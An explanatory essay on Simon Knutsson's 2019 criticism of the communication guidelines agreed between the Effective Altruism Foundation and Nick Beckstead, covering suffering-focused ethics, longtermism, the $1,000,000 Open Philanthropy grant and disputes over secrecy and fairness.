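# Simon Knutsson's criticism of the communication guidelines agreed between the Effective Altruism Foundation and Nick Beckstead

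## The people, the organisations and the disagreement about the future

In 2019 the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a charity that works mainly on future suffering, and Nick Beckstead, a philosopher then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote two non-public guidelines on how to write about the long-term future. EAF asked writers to do less to promote the idea that the future will probably be bad overall. That July, Open Philanthropy granted EAF $1,000,000. The philosopher Simon Knutsson, who had once worked for EAF's research institute, made the arrangement public in October. In *Problems in effective altruism and existential risk and what to do about them*, Knutsson (2019) criticised it as a way of suppressing ideas behind the scenes.

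Everyone involved was or had been part of effective altruism. Effective altruists use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. By 2019 many of them had concluded that this meant influencing the very distant future, but they disagreed about how valuable that future would be.

### Why a long future divides altruists

Longtermism is the view that influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Much longtermist work concerns existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. A smaller group works on suffering risks, or s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, for instance if a civilisation spreads suffering through space. Some risks are of both kinds, but painless extinction would be only an existential catastrophe, and a future with vast suffering and far more flourishing would be only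 an s-risk.

People who work on s-risks often hold some form of suffering-focused ethics (SFE), a family of moral views that prioritise reducing suffering over creating happiness or other goods. Negative utilitarianism, an extreme form of SFE, holds that one should minimise total suffering and that happiness counts for far less than suffering or for nothing. Future pessimism is the separate claim that the future will probably contain more disvalue than value.

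Values alone can make someone pessimistic about the future. In a made-up example, the future contains 1,000 units of happiness and 100 units of suffering. Someone who counts the two equally puts its value at +900, so a project that lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point is worth +9. Someone who gives suffering twenty times the weight gets 1,000 − 2,000 = −1,000, so the same project is worth −10. These two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether it would be good for humanity to survive, which makes cooperation between them delicate.

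People can hold suffering-focused ethics without taking the second position. Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019), in *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, wrote that most researchers who focus on reducing suffering expect a very positive long-term future on empirical grounds. Pessimists do not have to want extinction either. If humanity is likely to survive whatever anyone does, the useful work is to make its future less bad.

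### Beckstead's case for the far future

The best-known early defence of the optimistic position is Beckstead's doctoral dissertation. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, set out an argument in four premises:

1. Humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years.
2. If so, the expected value of the future is astronomically great.
3. Some things humanity could do now would, in expectation, change the course of that future by more than a ridiculously small amount.
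4. If premises 2 and 3 give us such a future and such actions, then what matters most, from a global perspective, is to do what is best for that course.

The conclusion is that shaping the far future matters most. The argument relies heavily on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Beckstead allows only a 1% chance that our descendants last a billion years, until the Earth becomes uninhabitable. If they do, he allows another 1% chance that they settle other star systems and last the 100 trillion years for which some stars will burn. Together, these give a 1 in 10,000 chance that civilisation lasts 100 trillion years, or 10 billion expected years. An improvement of one millionth, which Beckstead counts as large enough for premise 3, would then be worth 10,000 years of civilisation.

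Beckstead needs four further assumptions to conclude that a long future would be valuable. He assumes that a period in which people live good lives is better than one in which nothing of value happens (Additionality). He also assumes that how much value a period adds does not depend on what happens in other periods (Period Independence) or on when it occurs (Temporal Impartiality), and that an uncertain prospect is worth its expected value (Risk Neutrality). He spends much of the dissertation defending these assumptions against rival views in population ethics, the branch of philosophy that deals with the value of creating people.

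A strict negative utilitarian can accept the last three but will reject Additionality, because if happiness has no weight, an empty period is at least as good as any other. The same arithmetic then makes a very long future with suffering in it astronomically bad rather than astronomically good.

In his dissertation, Beckstead listed whether the expected value of the future is negative among the questions he did not try to settle, and noted that Derek Parfit, Bernard Williams and Arthur Schopenhauer had all wondered whether suffering outweighs the good in the world. He tended to think that history had been worth it and that the expected value was positive, but called this "an open question". He also said he was not very confident in his main thesis. The dissertation is therefore much more tentative than its title, but its practical conclusions were still far from what most suffering-focused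 altruists would want. For example, Beckstead wrote that he considered reducing suffering on factory farms much less important, relative to other causes, than he had before, because he thought it did little to shape the far future.

Beckstead thought that shaping the future could include lasting changes in values or institutions as well as preventing extinction. Longtermists have since given such changes more emphasis. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that avoiding near-term catastrophe is not enough, since a surviving civilisation could fall far short of what is possible. This brings some longtermists closer to the s-risk camp in practice, but the two sides still disagree about the value of happy lives.

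### Knutsson's "The World Destruction Argument"

The standard objection to negative utilitarianism is that if the only aim is to minimise suffering, then someone who could painlessly kill every sentient being ought to do it, since the dead do not suffer. According to the objection, this would plainly be wrong, so the theory is implausible. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised the problem against his own theory in 1955, and R. N. Smart published an English version in 1958. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who later endorsed Beckstead's guidelines, used the objection in a 2013 essay.

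Knutsson began *The World Destruction Argument* (2019), a paper for the philosophy journal *Inquiry*, while employed at EAF's research institute. In it, he replies that the objectors' own theory has the same problem. Many of them favour traditional utilitarianism, on which an act is right if and only if it results in at least as great a sum of well-being (positive minus negative) as any other available act. In his main case against it, Suboptimal Earth, someone can kill everyone on Earth and replace them with new beings, such as genetically modified animals, brains in vats or sentient machines. Total well-being would then be greater, perhaps only slightly, so traditional utilitarianism implies that the killing would be right. In a variant, Suboptimal Paradise, the victims live in a world with no suffering, and their killer replaces them with beings who have slightly more well-being in total.

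Dale Jamieson had already described a "Replacement Argument" against total utilitarianism in 1984. Knutsson complains that philosophers have barely mentioned it since, while they continue to cite its counterpart against negative utilitarianism.

Knutsson goes further and argues that the traditional utilitarian's killing, done to make room for more happiness, is worse than killing to prevent harm. He considers killing to prevent harm among the least objectionable kinds, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots someone who is about to attack the public, and he thinks killing for more happiness lacks that justification. His case rests partly on his view that nothing has positive value for an individual, so that even the best experiences are at most free of trouble. Anyone who accepts Beckstead's Additionality will reject that view.

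Knutsson claims in the paper that this type of argument gives no reason to prefer traditional to negative utilitarianism. He does not recommend killing anyone, and he lists practical reasons why a negative utilitarian might never find extinction the best option: wild animals would go on suffering after humans were gone, sentient life could evolve again, and an attempt to cause extinction with advanced AI might fill space with new sentient beings. He adds that both kinds of utilitarian have strong tactical reasons to compromise with people who hold other values.

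An obvious reply is that it also matters how often, and in what circumstances, a theory implies that everyone should die. Negative utilitarianism probably implies this in more scenarios, including some where it is especially hard to accept. For example, a strict negative utilitarian would have reason to end a near-utopia in which everyone knows that a tiny risk of extreme suffering remains and wants to go on living anyway. Knutsson anticipates the general point and replies that saying a theory has this implication in "fewer" scenarios is too unclear until someone specifies how to count them. He also points to scenarios in which only traditional utilitarianism implies that everyone should be killed and replaced, because the replacements would have more suffering but also more happiness, with a greater sum of wellbeing overall.

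Knutsson is right that traditional and strict negative utilitarianism each endorse killing everyone in some cases where the other does not. But suppose the only choice is between painlessly ending all sentient life, with nothing to replace it, and leaving it alone. Traditional utilitarianism then permits the killing only if the future would have no positive balance of well-being. Strict negative utilitarianism always permits it, and requires it if there would be any future suffering. Knutsson's comparison therefore answers people who think traditional utilitarianism could never endorse killing everyone, but it is weaker on extinction without replacement, which is the case EAF's guidelines address. Their authors feared that a reader persuaded that the future would be bad might contemplate causing human extinction.

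### Who the parties are

In its plans for 2018, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) described itself as a Berlin-based charity that raised money for other charities, built up the German-speaking effective altruism community and researched s-risks. Its research arm was the Foundational Research Institute (FRI). By the end of 2019, EAF had moved to London, had a team of six and had made s-risks its main focus. Its co-executive directors, Jonas Vollmer and Stefan Torges, wrote the EAF guidelines with Lukas Gloor and David Althaus. In 2020, EAF merged its s-risk work with FRI under a new name, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), according to CLR's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*.

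According to the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), the two sides of longtermism had hardly worked together until 2018, although they overlapped in philosophy and in their interest in AI. EAF wrote in its *Plans for 2020* (2019) that s-risk work had received less engagement as a result. After feedback from others in the community, EAF had turned from public moral advocacy towards research and had encouraged other people concerned with s-risks to do the same. The guidelines extended this existing policy.

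Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, got most of its money in 2019 from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Beckstead was its program officer for effective altruism, and Open Philanthropy lists him and Claire Zabel as the investigators of the EAF grant. He was also a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), one of the movement's central organisations, and a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford institute that Nick Bostrom led. Earlier he had been director of research at Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, and a summer analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, according to *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* (Muehlhauser, 2013).

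Knutsson had also worked in these circles. By his own account, he volunteered for GiveWell from 2008 and became a research analyst there in 2010, when it had about four staff. He later chaired the board of Animal Charity Evaluators, which evaluates animal charities roughly as GiveWell evaluates charities that help people, and then worked as a researcher at FRI. He also led Sweden's political party for animals. In 2019 he was a doctoral student in practical philosophy at Stockholm University and was still listed on FRI's website, but no longer worked for EAF or FRI. His position matters for the dispute because EAF intended its guidelines for independent writers and university employees as well as its own staff.

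### Timeline for 2019

- **March:** EAF and FRI staff write the first version of the EAF guidelines.
- **3 July:** Beckstead last updates version 1.6 of his own document, *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (2019).
- **July:** Open Philanthropy's $1,000,000 grant to EAF. Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, gives the month of the award and no day, so the grant could fall before or after the next entry.
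- **18 July:** Torges shares both documents with Knutsson.
- **29 July:** Knutsson, who has criticised the guidelines to their authors, proposes that FRI take him off its website. FRI does so.
- **16 October:** Knutsson publishes his essay.
- **23 December:** The Effective Altruism Foundation posts its plans for 2020, with a short account of both sets of guidelines. It published the documents themselves only later, apparently in 2020, and added links to them to the post. The public version of its own set dates from 10 September 2019, almost two months after Torges first showed the document to Knutsson.

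## What the two sets of guidelines ask writers to do

EAF wrote its guidelines first. According to Vollmer and colleagues, Beckstead wrote his in response, to encourage other organisations to communicate more cooperatively towards suffering-focused altruists. EAF's guidelines are for people who write about the long-term future from a suffering-focused perspective, while Beckstead's are mainly for the effective altruist organisations that write about longtermism and existential risk.

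### Why EAF wanted less future pessimism

EAF worried about people who hold three beliefs at once, a combination it called NNT:

1. Negative future: on its current course, human civilisation will probably produce more disvalue than value.
2. Naive consequentialist unilateralism: one should always maximise expected value from one's own narrow perspective, even against common-sense rules of thumb and the values of most other people.
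3. Taking ideas seriously: people should treat their stated beliefs and goals as literal guides to action, and look for creative, unconventional ways to pursue them.

On its own, expecting a bad future might lead someone to try to improve it. If they are also a unilateralist, other people's wish to go on living will not restrain them, and if they take ideas seriously too, they may start looking for a way to end humanity. Vollmer and colleagues wrote that this combination greatly increases the risk of harm but does not necessarily lead to it, because the outcome depends on a person's other beliefs. They knew of no specific instances of wrongful aggression and did not estimate how many people hold all three beliefs.

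EAF could have tried to make any of the three beliefs less common. It already discouraged unilateralism, and it did not want to discourage taking ideas seriously, which it regarded as central to effective altruism. But some readers would be unilateralists whatever EAF wrote, and its work might persuade them that the future would be bad. So it chose to reduce advocacy of that view while continuing to discourage unilateralism.

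This has a drawback that EAF hardly discusses. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 readers of a pessimistic essay holds the other two beliefs. Withholding the essay from that one reader, who might be dangerous, also keeps its argument from 999 harmless people. That could still be worthwhile when the possible harm is extinction, but it depends on how common such readers are and whether they would have reached the same conclusion anyway.

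EAF also thought that violence would damage its cause. An attempt to cause extinction would very likely fail or backfire, and would plausibly increase suffering. Mistrust could keep suffering-focused altruists out of work on AI alignment, and EAF thought they could do no further work at all if they became a "despised group".

In a footnote, Vollmer and colleagues say they take no position on whether moral advocacy in general is cooperative, because their main concern is harmful unilateral action. But in practice the guidelines discourage some moral advocacy. In the sentence with that footnote, they call it uncooperative to promote even parts of NNT, and some people's belief that the future will be negative follows from their values. Someone who gives suffering twenty times the weight of happiness may find it hard to explain that view fully without implying that the future could be bad overall.

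### EAF's four recommendations

EAF encourages people to follow its advice in all public communication, including personal blogs, social media, meetups, books and scholarly publications. Knutsson understood from a conversation with Torges that the guidelines were binding on people EAF employed or funded. For everyone else they were a request, and EAF said it did not presume to speak for the whole suffering-focused community.

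The main recommendation is to minimise the chance that readers will contemplate causing extinction. Authors should also consider how others might misunderstand or misrepresent their ideas. Vollmer and colleagues consider a text particularly risky if it praises efforts to increase extinction risk, draws attention to the option of destroying the world or suggests methods. They encourage authors to reconsider publishing a text if such ideas are at its core. This part of the document links to Knutsson's *The World Destruction Argument*, apparently as an example of risky content, and to an essay by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger about a benevolent AI that concludes it would be better for us not to exist.

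EAF generally recommended writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks "without mentioning how the future could be bad overall". It expected this to do about as much good with fewer downsides, since many articles already covered the theoretical questions. Authors could also share risky texts with researchers as Google documents or PDFs instead of posting them publicly online. EAF said it had raised awareness of s-risks this way.

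Authors who still want to discuss the fundamental questions should do so in a balanced way. EAF encourages them to "go beyond academic norms" by including some of the best arguments against their own position and, if appropriate, mentioning that these arguments are widely accepted in effective altruism. For opposing views about value, it suggests Beckstead's dissertation, *The Worseness of Nonexistence* by Theron Pummer, and *Moments of Bliss*, a Facebook comment by the researcher Carl Shulman. For reasons to expect a good future, it suggests Paul Christiano's *Why might the future be good?*, Ben West's *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good*, and a post by Shulman on whether pain and pleasure are equally energy-efficient.

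EAF also suggests emphasising moral uncertainty, with references to Bostrom, MacAskill, an introductory entry on the website EA Concepts, and a paper by Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord on uncertainty about population ethics. Knutsson objected to how many of these references were to Beckstead and his colleagues. In a message to Torges, Knutsson (2019) said the July version might have asked readers to "strongly consider" certain texts, but in September the wording was "could consider".

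The other two recommendations are less contentious. EAF asks authors to promote cooperation and compromise, and to acknowledge that people can also improve the long-term future by preventing extinction or making sure civilisation flourishes. It lists nine works on cooperation, including Ord's *Moral Trade*, about deals between people with different values, and Bostrom's *The Unilateralist's Curse*. The curse is that when several people can each take an action alone, the one who most overestimates its value is likely to go ahead, even if everyone else rightly holds back. EAF also asks authors to use vivid descriptions of suffering or dystopian futures only where they are integral to the main point, and to give them context, because they might provoke rash decisions and distort readers' sense of how likely those outcomes are.

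A checklist gives steps for applying this advice. Before writing, writers should consider whether a practical topic would achieve most of the benefit with less risk, whether the text would add enough to existing work, and whether they could write it with someone who disagrees. Before publishing, they should imagine their least sophisticated reader, check that they have treated other views charitably, and consider asking for comments from people with different views and from Vollmer or Gloor.

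Vollmer and colleagues write that they do not ask anyone to lie or distort their views, and that authors should choose honesty if they cannot reconcile it with cooperation. This means an author does not have to endorse Beckstead's view, but it gives less protection to someone deciding whether to raise the subject at all, since a person can leave out an opinion without lying.

### What Beckstead asks of other longtermists

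Beckstead obtained endorsements from five organisations: 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice; the Centre for Effective Altruism; the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills; the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety; and Open Philanthropy. Bostrom, MacAskill, Ord and Shulman endorsed the guidelines as individuals. EAF had also named the Future of Humanity Institute and Oxford's Global Priorities Institute among the organisations Beckstead wanted to reach, but neither is on his list of endorsers. In a message that Knutsson quotes, Torges said the Global Priorities Institute had reservations, apparently about academics endorsing such guidelines.

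Beckstead asks authors to acknowledge that the future could be highly flawed, and perhaps contain great suffering, even if humanity avoids extinction. He suggests possible causes, such as a failure to align AI, conflict between advanced AI systems, or a single world power with bad principles. He also asks them not to imply that longtermism is only about extinction, and suggests they could mention other ways to improve the future, such as preventing AI arms races or building a more inclusive and reflective culture.

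They should also state assumptions that suffering-focused readers might reject. Beckstead's two examples are that it is very valuable for many flourishing future generations to exist and that future lives will be good on average. The first is close to what he called Additionality in his dissertation.

Authors are advised to discuss ways to reduce astronomical harms where appropriate, and this advice is in bold because it was especially important to EAF. But Beckstead recommends this only if the author is comfortable with it, thinks it would plausibly help, and follows EAF's guidelines, and only if the audience is likely to be receptive (for example, advanced readers who are open to unusual ideas, rather than the general public).

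Beckstead also recommends highlighting ideas that push against extremism, and suggests eight texts for this, all of which EAF suggests too. He recommends that authors read four works on suffering to understand the other side: *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, *S-risks*, *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* and *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*. EAF, by contrast, suggests that its authors cite their opponents. Beckstead also suggests that anyone writing a foundational work on longtermism consider asking someone familiar with s-risks, such as Vollmer or Gloor, for comments.

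Like EAF, Beckstead puts truth above cooperation, but he is more specific. He says authors should not treat ideas as more plausible than they believe them to be, discuss hypotheses they consider too implausible, support proposals they find unpromising, or cite work they think does not deserve citation. EAF has no such rule about citations, although it trusts authors to choose appropriate sources.

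In almost identical passages, EAF and Beckstead condemn "straightforward and severe violations of common sense ethics that involve violence" and make clear that people who commit or advocate them are unwelcome in the community. This would include robbing a bank at gunpoint to fund a good cause but not lying to donors, because lying is not violent. Both add that many of the acts outside the rule are also wrong. EAF asks people to tell Vollmer about anyone who is seriously considering or discussing such violence, and Beckstead asks them to tell Claire Zabel or Julia Wise. EAF credits the examples to Beckstead, while Beckstead writes that his position mirrors EAF's, so it is unclear who drafted the rest.

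### What each side could gain

EAF presents the arrangement as moral cooperation, in which people with different values each give some weight to the others' concerns so that all do better by their own values. Vollmer and colleagues support this with common sense, Kantian ethics and the work of Derek Parfit. They also mention a more exotic argument, multiverse-wide superrationality. If many agents elsewhere in a vast universe reason as you do but have other values, your decision to cooperate is evidence that they will cooperate too, which is good by your values even though you will never meet them.

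EAF also expected to benefit from joint retreats with leading AI alignment researchers, better access to large donors and talented people, and advice from senior researchers. When Torges sent Knutsson the guidelines in July, he acknowledged that EAF would do less to promote future pessimism and attention to s-risks, but he thought this would be worth it because more widely read authors would take EAF's perspective into account. EAF had already commented on important 80,000 Hours content and on Ord's forthcoming book about existential risk, and Beckstead had invited people to EAF's research retreat in May. EAF reported that 21 researchers, some from DeepMind and OpenAI, attended its May workshop near San Francisco and rated it about four times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done.

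A deal like this can benefit both sides and still be uneven. In an invented example, a suffering-focused group loses 10 units of value by toning down its pessimism but gains 25 because other authors discuss s-risks, for a net gain of 15. The other group loses 2 units by adding those discussions and gains 62 from the reduction in pessimism, for a net gain of 60. If the other group had done more, losing 12 units instead of 2 and giving the suffering-focused group 55 instead of 25, the net gains would have been 45 for the suffering-focused group and 50 for the other. The comparison is loose because each group measures value in its own way, but it shows that calling a deal "win-win", as Torges did, does not establish that it is fair.

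Individuals can also lose from a deal that helps their group. Someone who mainly wants to spread suffering-focused values might count toning down the pessimism as a loss of 30 units, which would leave them 5 worse off overall. Someone who mainly wants more research on preventing s-risks could be delighted with the same deal.

### Two essays under the guidelines

Suppose Anna has written an essay arguing that the future will probably be bad because no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. Under EAF's checklist, she should first ask whether she could write about something more practical, such as preventing conflict between AI systems. If she wants to keep her topic, she should consider whether the essay might make extinction seem attractive. If that idea is central, she should reconsider publishing the essay, and perhaps send it to researchers as a PDF.

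If Anna does publish, EAF would encourage her to include some of the best arguments against her view, perhaps citing Beckstead or Pummer, and to mention that many effective altruists accept these arguments. It would also ask her to consider emphasising moral uncertainty, to acknowledge the value of other longtermist work and to cut unnecessary graphic passages. She may still publish, and she need not pretend to have changed her mind, but if she follows the general recommendation, she will write a different essay.

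Ben has written an essay arguing that preventing extinction is overwhelmingly important because trillions of people could live good lives. Beckstead would ask him to add that survival could also lead to a very bad future, and to state his assumptions that extra happy lives are valuable and that future lives will be good on average. Ben might mention AI arms races and cite something on moral uncertainty. If he is writing for an advanced audience, he could discuss how to reduce astronomical suffering, provided he follows EAF's guidelines.

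These changes could make Ben's essay noticeably more balanced, but they would not change his thesis. Beckstead does not ask him to consider a different topic, keep the essay off the internet or present the best arguments for suffering-focused ethics.

The difference is partly due to the dangers EAF had in mind. A reader who takes Anna's conclusion to an extreme might try to kill everyone. An extreme reader of Ben's essay would want humanity to survive, but could still justify terrible acts by pointing to trillions of future lives. Beckstead recognises that discussing the distant future in broadly consequentialist terms carries this kind of risk. His remedy is to cite work on restraint and moral uncertainty, whereas EAF's remedy includes arguing less for the troubling belief.

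### The argument over fairness

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) described both sets of guidelines in its plans for 2020, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2019. A commenter who had previously thought that EAF had made a one-sided compromise in return for grants welcomed Beckstead's guidelines, but argued that the trade still looked asymmetric. The commenter reasoned that classical utilitarians should already care about flawed futures and s-risks, so mentioning them is not much of a compromise, while suffering-focused authors would have to undermine their own views. The commenter also asked whether Beckstead mentioned negative utilitarianism, other views that give special weight to suffering or to the worst off, or moral uncertainty about population ethics.

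Beckstead refers to suffering-focused ethics in general but does not name any of those views. He asks writers to flag their assumption that happy future generations are valuable, which is a concession about values as well as risks. He also recommends work on moral uncertainty, but only EAF's list includes Greaves and Ord's paper on uncertainty about population ethics.

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) replied that both sets of guidelines ask writers to mention moral uncertainty and the arguments that matter most to the other side, and to represent their own views honestly. It thought nuanced and balanced arguments would also do more to persuade effective altruists of suffering-focused ethics, but was less sure about people outside the movement. It said that most of the feedback had been positive and that it would reassess the guidelines and could discontinue them. In the original post,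 EAF had admitted that it should have sought feedback more systematically and that some people in its network were dissatisfied.

The reply is right that the two texts are similar on moral uncertainty, cooperation and honesty. But it does not address EAF's advice to avoid the subject of a bad future or to circulate some texts privately, neither of which Beckstead asks of his own side. The point about persuasion doesn't address this advice either. Anna's essay might well convince more people if she answered the best objections to it, but that is a reason to write a balanced essay about future pessimism, and EAF generally recommends writing about something else.

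The commenter had also suggested that there might be room for two organisations, one that worked on s-risks and emphasised moral uncertainty and another that promoted suffering-focused views. After EAF published the guidelines, the commenter still saw a difference in what each side had to do but accepted that the deal "might be fair anyway". Finally, the commenter asked whether EAF would discourage people from arguing against work on extinction risks, or for voluntary human extinction. EAF replied briefly that arguing against work on extinction risks seemed fine, but that advocating voluntary extinction might inspire riskier content, depending on the framing and context. An author could therefore urge people to work on something other than preventing extinction, but would need to take care if the reason was that the future will probably be bad.

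## The $1,000,000 grant and the funder's part in the agreement

EAF asked more of its writers than Beckstead asked of his. In the same year, Open Philanthropy, Beckstead's employer, gave EAF $1,000,000. Knutsson asked whether it gave the money partly to silence pessimistic views about ethics and value, but he did not claim to know.

### What Open Philanthropy said about the grant

Open Philanthropy gave the money over two years to support some of EAF's research and its general operations. On the grant's public page, it wrote that it shared EAF's wish to prevent suffering, but that speculative, suffering-focused work "needs to be communicated about carefully" and could otherwise be counterproductive. It was therefore ambivalent about EAF's work so far, though unambiguously positive about some projects. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage EAF and other grantees in the area to approach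 longtermism with "greater emphasis on shared objectives between different value systems". Open Philanthropy counted the grant as part of its work to grow and support the effective altruism community.

The funder was open about wanting to influence how EAF worked and communicated. But it did not mention on the page that one of the two grant investigators had written guidelines on the same subject, that Open Philanthropy had endorsed them, or that EAF had its own set. EAF staff reviewed the page before publication, so both organisations had a chance to add this.

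Knutsson wondered whether Beckstead had dealt with EAF as part of his job or as a private person. Beckstead listed his employer among the endorsers of his guidelines, and anyone who wanted to share them further had to ask a contact at an Open Philanthropy email address. One of the two people he named to receive reports of planned violence was Claire Zabel, the grant's other investigator. These details make it hard to regard the guidelines as a private project, though they don't show that Open Philanthropy told him to write them.

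The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) budgeted $994,000 for 2020, so the grant was enough to cover about a year's spending, or half its spending for two years. In early November 2019, EAF had $1,305,000 in reserves, which it said would last 15 months. EAF did not say how much of the grant it had received by then, but if it had received all of it, its reserves would have lasted less than four months without the grant. A charity of this size has good reason to care what such a donor thinks, even if the donor never sets a condition.

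### What Knutsson heard in conversation

Knutsson writes that he gathered from a manager at EAF that the grant might not have been made if EAF had not written its guidelines. He also gathered from a conversation that Beckstead was involved in the part of EAF's document that discourages people from promoting future pessimism. Both claims are his impressions of conversations he does not quote. He says only that the grant "might not" have been made, so it is unclear how much the guidelines mattered.

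Knutsson also says someone told him, in essence, that he could probably get future funding if he followed the guidelines. He does not name the speaker or say where the money would come from. It could have come from EAF's own fund, which made six grants worth $221,306 in 2019 and had another $600,000 available. Knutsson understood that the guidelines bound people EAF funded, so the speaker may have been explaining EAF's grant terms. For Knutsson, though, those terms would have meant being paid to write less about a view he took seriously.

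Open Philanthropy described its grant as support for research and general operations, but EAF said the money would also support grantmaking. If so, some of Open Philanthropy's money could have reached individual writers through EAF, on EAF's terms.

One written message suggests that Beckstead took an interest in who accepted the guidelines. On 26 July Torges asked Knutsson whether he could tell "Nick" that Knutsson was not comfortable endorsing them because of his position as an academic. Knutsson agreed that Torges could give this as part of the reason. Knutsson presumes that Nick was Beckstead, and wondered why a grantmaker would need to know whether a doctoral student in Stockholm endorsed such a document. Plausibly, Beckstead was collecting endorsements and wanted to know how widely suffering-focused writers would cooperate. That would be normal when two communities negotiate an agreement,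 but it also meant that someone who helped decide on grants might learn which writers had declined.

Knutsson also writes that Beckstead, if he had the power to influence the grant, may have seen it as an opportunity to spread his own ethical views and suppress competing ones, and that he and others may have exaggerated their fear of violence to get EAF to act. He says the same could be true of Open Philanthropy as an organisation. As an investigator, Beckstead presumably had some influence over the grant. But Knutsson has no direct evidence of this motive, and the same facts fit a funder that was sincerely worried about extremists. Knutsson does not accuse anyone at EAF or FRI of malice.

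### The questions that nobody answered

About two weeks after publishing his essay, Knutsson began sending detailed questions. He wrote to Open Philanthropy on 31 October and 5 November 2019. Among other things, he asked:

- whether it had ever recommended a grant and, without saying so publicly, required or encouraged the recipient not to write favourably about the idea that the future will be bad overall;
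- whether the grant to EAF was explicitly or implicitly conditional on EAF writing or distributing guidelines;
- whether Beckstead or a colleague had told EAF that guidelines would make a grant more likely or larger;
- whether Beckstead had influenced, or tried to influence, what EAF wrote or its decision to write guidelines at all, and in what capacity.

Someone at Open Philanthropy replied that they had nothing to add beyond the grant page, which does not answer any of these questions.

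Knutsson (2019) also describes his Slack exchange with Torges. On 2 November he asked Torges whether anyone outside EAF had given opinions on which texts the guidelines should recommend, and whether Beckstead had asked for the guidelines, edited them or commented on them. He asked to see the July version again, or at least for Torges to check its wording. He also asked whether anyone at Open Philanthropy had indicated that a grant would be more likely or larger if EAF wrote the guidelines, distributed them or phrased them in a certain way.

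Torges replied on 4 November that he could not share further information. The next day Knutsson wrote again with what he called "just a few simple questions". He asked whether Beckstead had wanted the guidelines to encourage references to his own dissertation, or to other work by him or his colleagues. He also asked whether Open Philanthropy had required or encouraged EAF not to endorse future pessimism in public. On 7 November Torges replied that EAF was not interested in engaging with him on the issue. Both replies are given here as Knutsson summarized them, because Torges had not given him permission to publish them.

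Knutsson could not find contact details for Beckstead online at first. He wrote to Beckstead on Messenger and LinkedIn on 2 January 2020 and had seen no reply by 29 January.

Organisations often decline to discuss a grant, and Open Philanthropy and EAF had particular reason to be wary of Knutsson. He had accused them publicly before asking most of these questions, and had written that he could not take the replies of some of the people he criticised at face value. Even so, if Open Philanthropy had set no condition, it could have said so in a sentence. Knutsson pointed out that Open Philanthropy called openness "a core value" and that EAF said it strove for "full transparency". Their silence is a fair reason to criticise both organisations by their own standards, but only weak evidence of a secret deal.

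### Secrecy and publication

Knutsson's objection to secrecy does not depend on the grant. He thought it deceived people to coordinate behind the scenes on which moral views to write about. A reader who sees few essays arguing that the future will be bad may conclude that few thoughtful people believe it, unless she knows that an influential organisation has asked writers to avoid the subject and can take that into account.

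EAF's guidelines differed from the internal communication policies that many organisations keep private, because EAF also wanted people outside the organisation to follow them, including academics, whose readers expect them to choose their topics independently. It also asked people to check with Torges before sharing the document. EAF might have worried that publishing a text about readers who contemplate causing extinction would draw attention to the idea, but it did not give this reason when it explained the delay.

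In its end-of-year post in December, the Effective Altruism Foundation wrote that it had worked with Beckstead to develop the guidelines and had sent its own set to the most active authors. It had planned to give only a general update at the end of the year. Some community members suggested making the guidelines transparent to the community, and EAF agreed. In its list of the year's mistakes, it said it should have published the guidelines in full sooner and sought feedback more systematically.

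With this, EAF conceded much of the objection. How much Knutsson's essay contributed is less clear, because EAF did not mention him in that passage. In the comments, EAF said that an earlier post about the guidelines had given readers an incomplete or incorrect impression by mentioning Beckstead's set only in passing, and that the two sets went out at the same time and linked to each other. EAF's complaint about how people understood the deal is reasonable, but they could have judged Beckstead's side of it more easily if the documents had been public.

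The public version of EAF's guidelines dates from September, after the grant and after Knutsson's criticism. Knutsson believes that EAF revised the text in response and may have softened it. EAF would not give him the July version, so outsiders cannot check what EAF asked of writers in July, when Open Philanthropy awarded the grant.

In the post, EAF also wrote that it expected its guidelines to result in "increased interest in s-risks by major funders", and added in brackets "including the Open Philanthropy Project's grant". EAF therefore seems to have seen the grant as one of the benefits of the guidelines. When a commenter described the arrangement as a trade in which EAF received grant money, EAF defended the guidelines on other grounds and neither accepted nor disputed the point about money.

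### What happened to the agreement after 2019

EAF had planned to reassess the guidelines at the end of 2020. By then it had become the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), and it postponed the reassessment to 2021. According to CLR's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*, it then talked to Open Philanthropy staff and decided to extend its "commitment to the communication guidelines until at least the end of 2022". It could not devote as many resources to the reassessment as it wanted, so it planned a more thorough one for 2022.

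CLR announced no change in the terms and summarised both sets of guidelines in almost the same words EAF had used in 2019. It did not say whether Open Philanthropy had asked for the extension, or whether Beckstead's endorsers had renewed their side of the arrangement.

The extension took the commitment well past the two years of the 2019 grant, which counts somewhat against the idea that EAF was simply providing a service for a fixed payment. By late 2021 CLR also relied mainly on another funder, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, and said it might face serious difficulties without that support. On the other hand, CLR consulted Open Philanthropy before deciding, and a charity can want to stay on good terms with a large donor after a grant runs out. CLR may also have kept the guidelines because it still agreed with them.

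The guidelines did not stop everyone in CLR's network from questioning the value of preventing extinction. In the same review, CLR listed a 2021 post by Anthony DiGiovanni, who later worked at CLR, among the work of its research fellows and grantees. The post criticised the claim that reducing extinction risk has positive expected value. This is only one example, but it shows that CLR was willing to take public credit for work on the subject while its commitment was in force.

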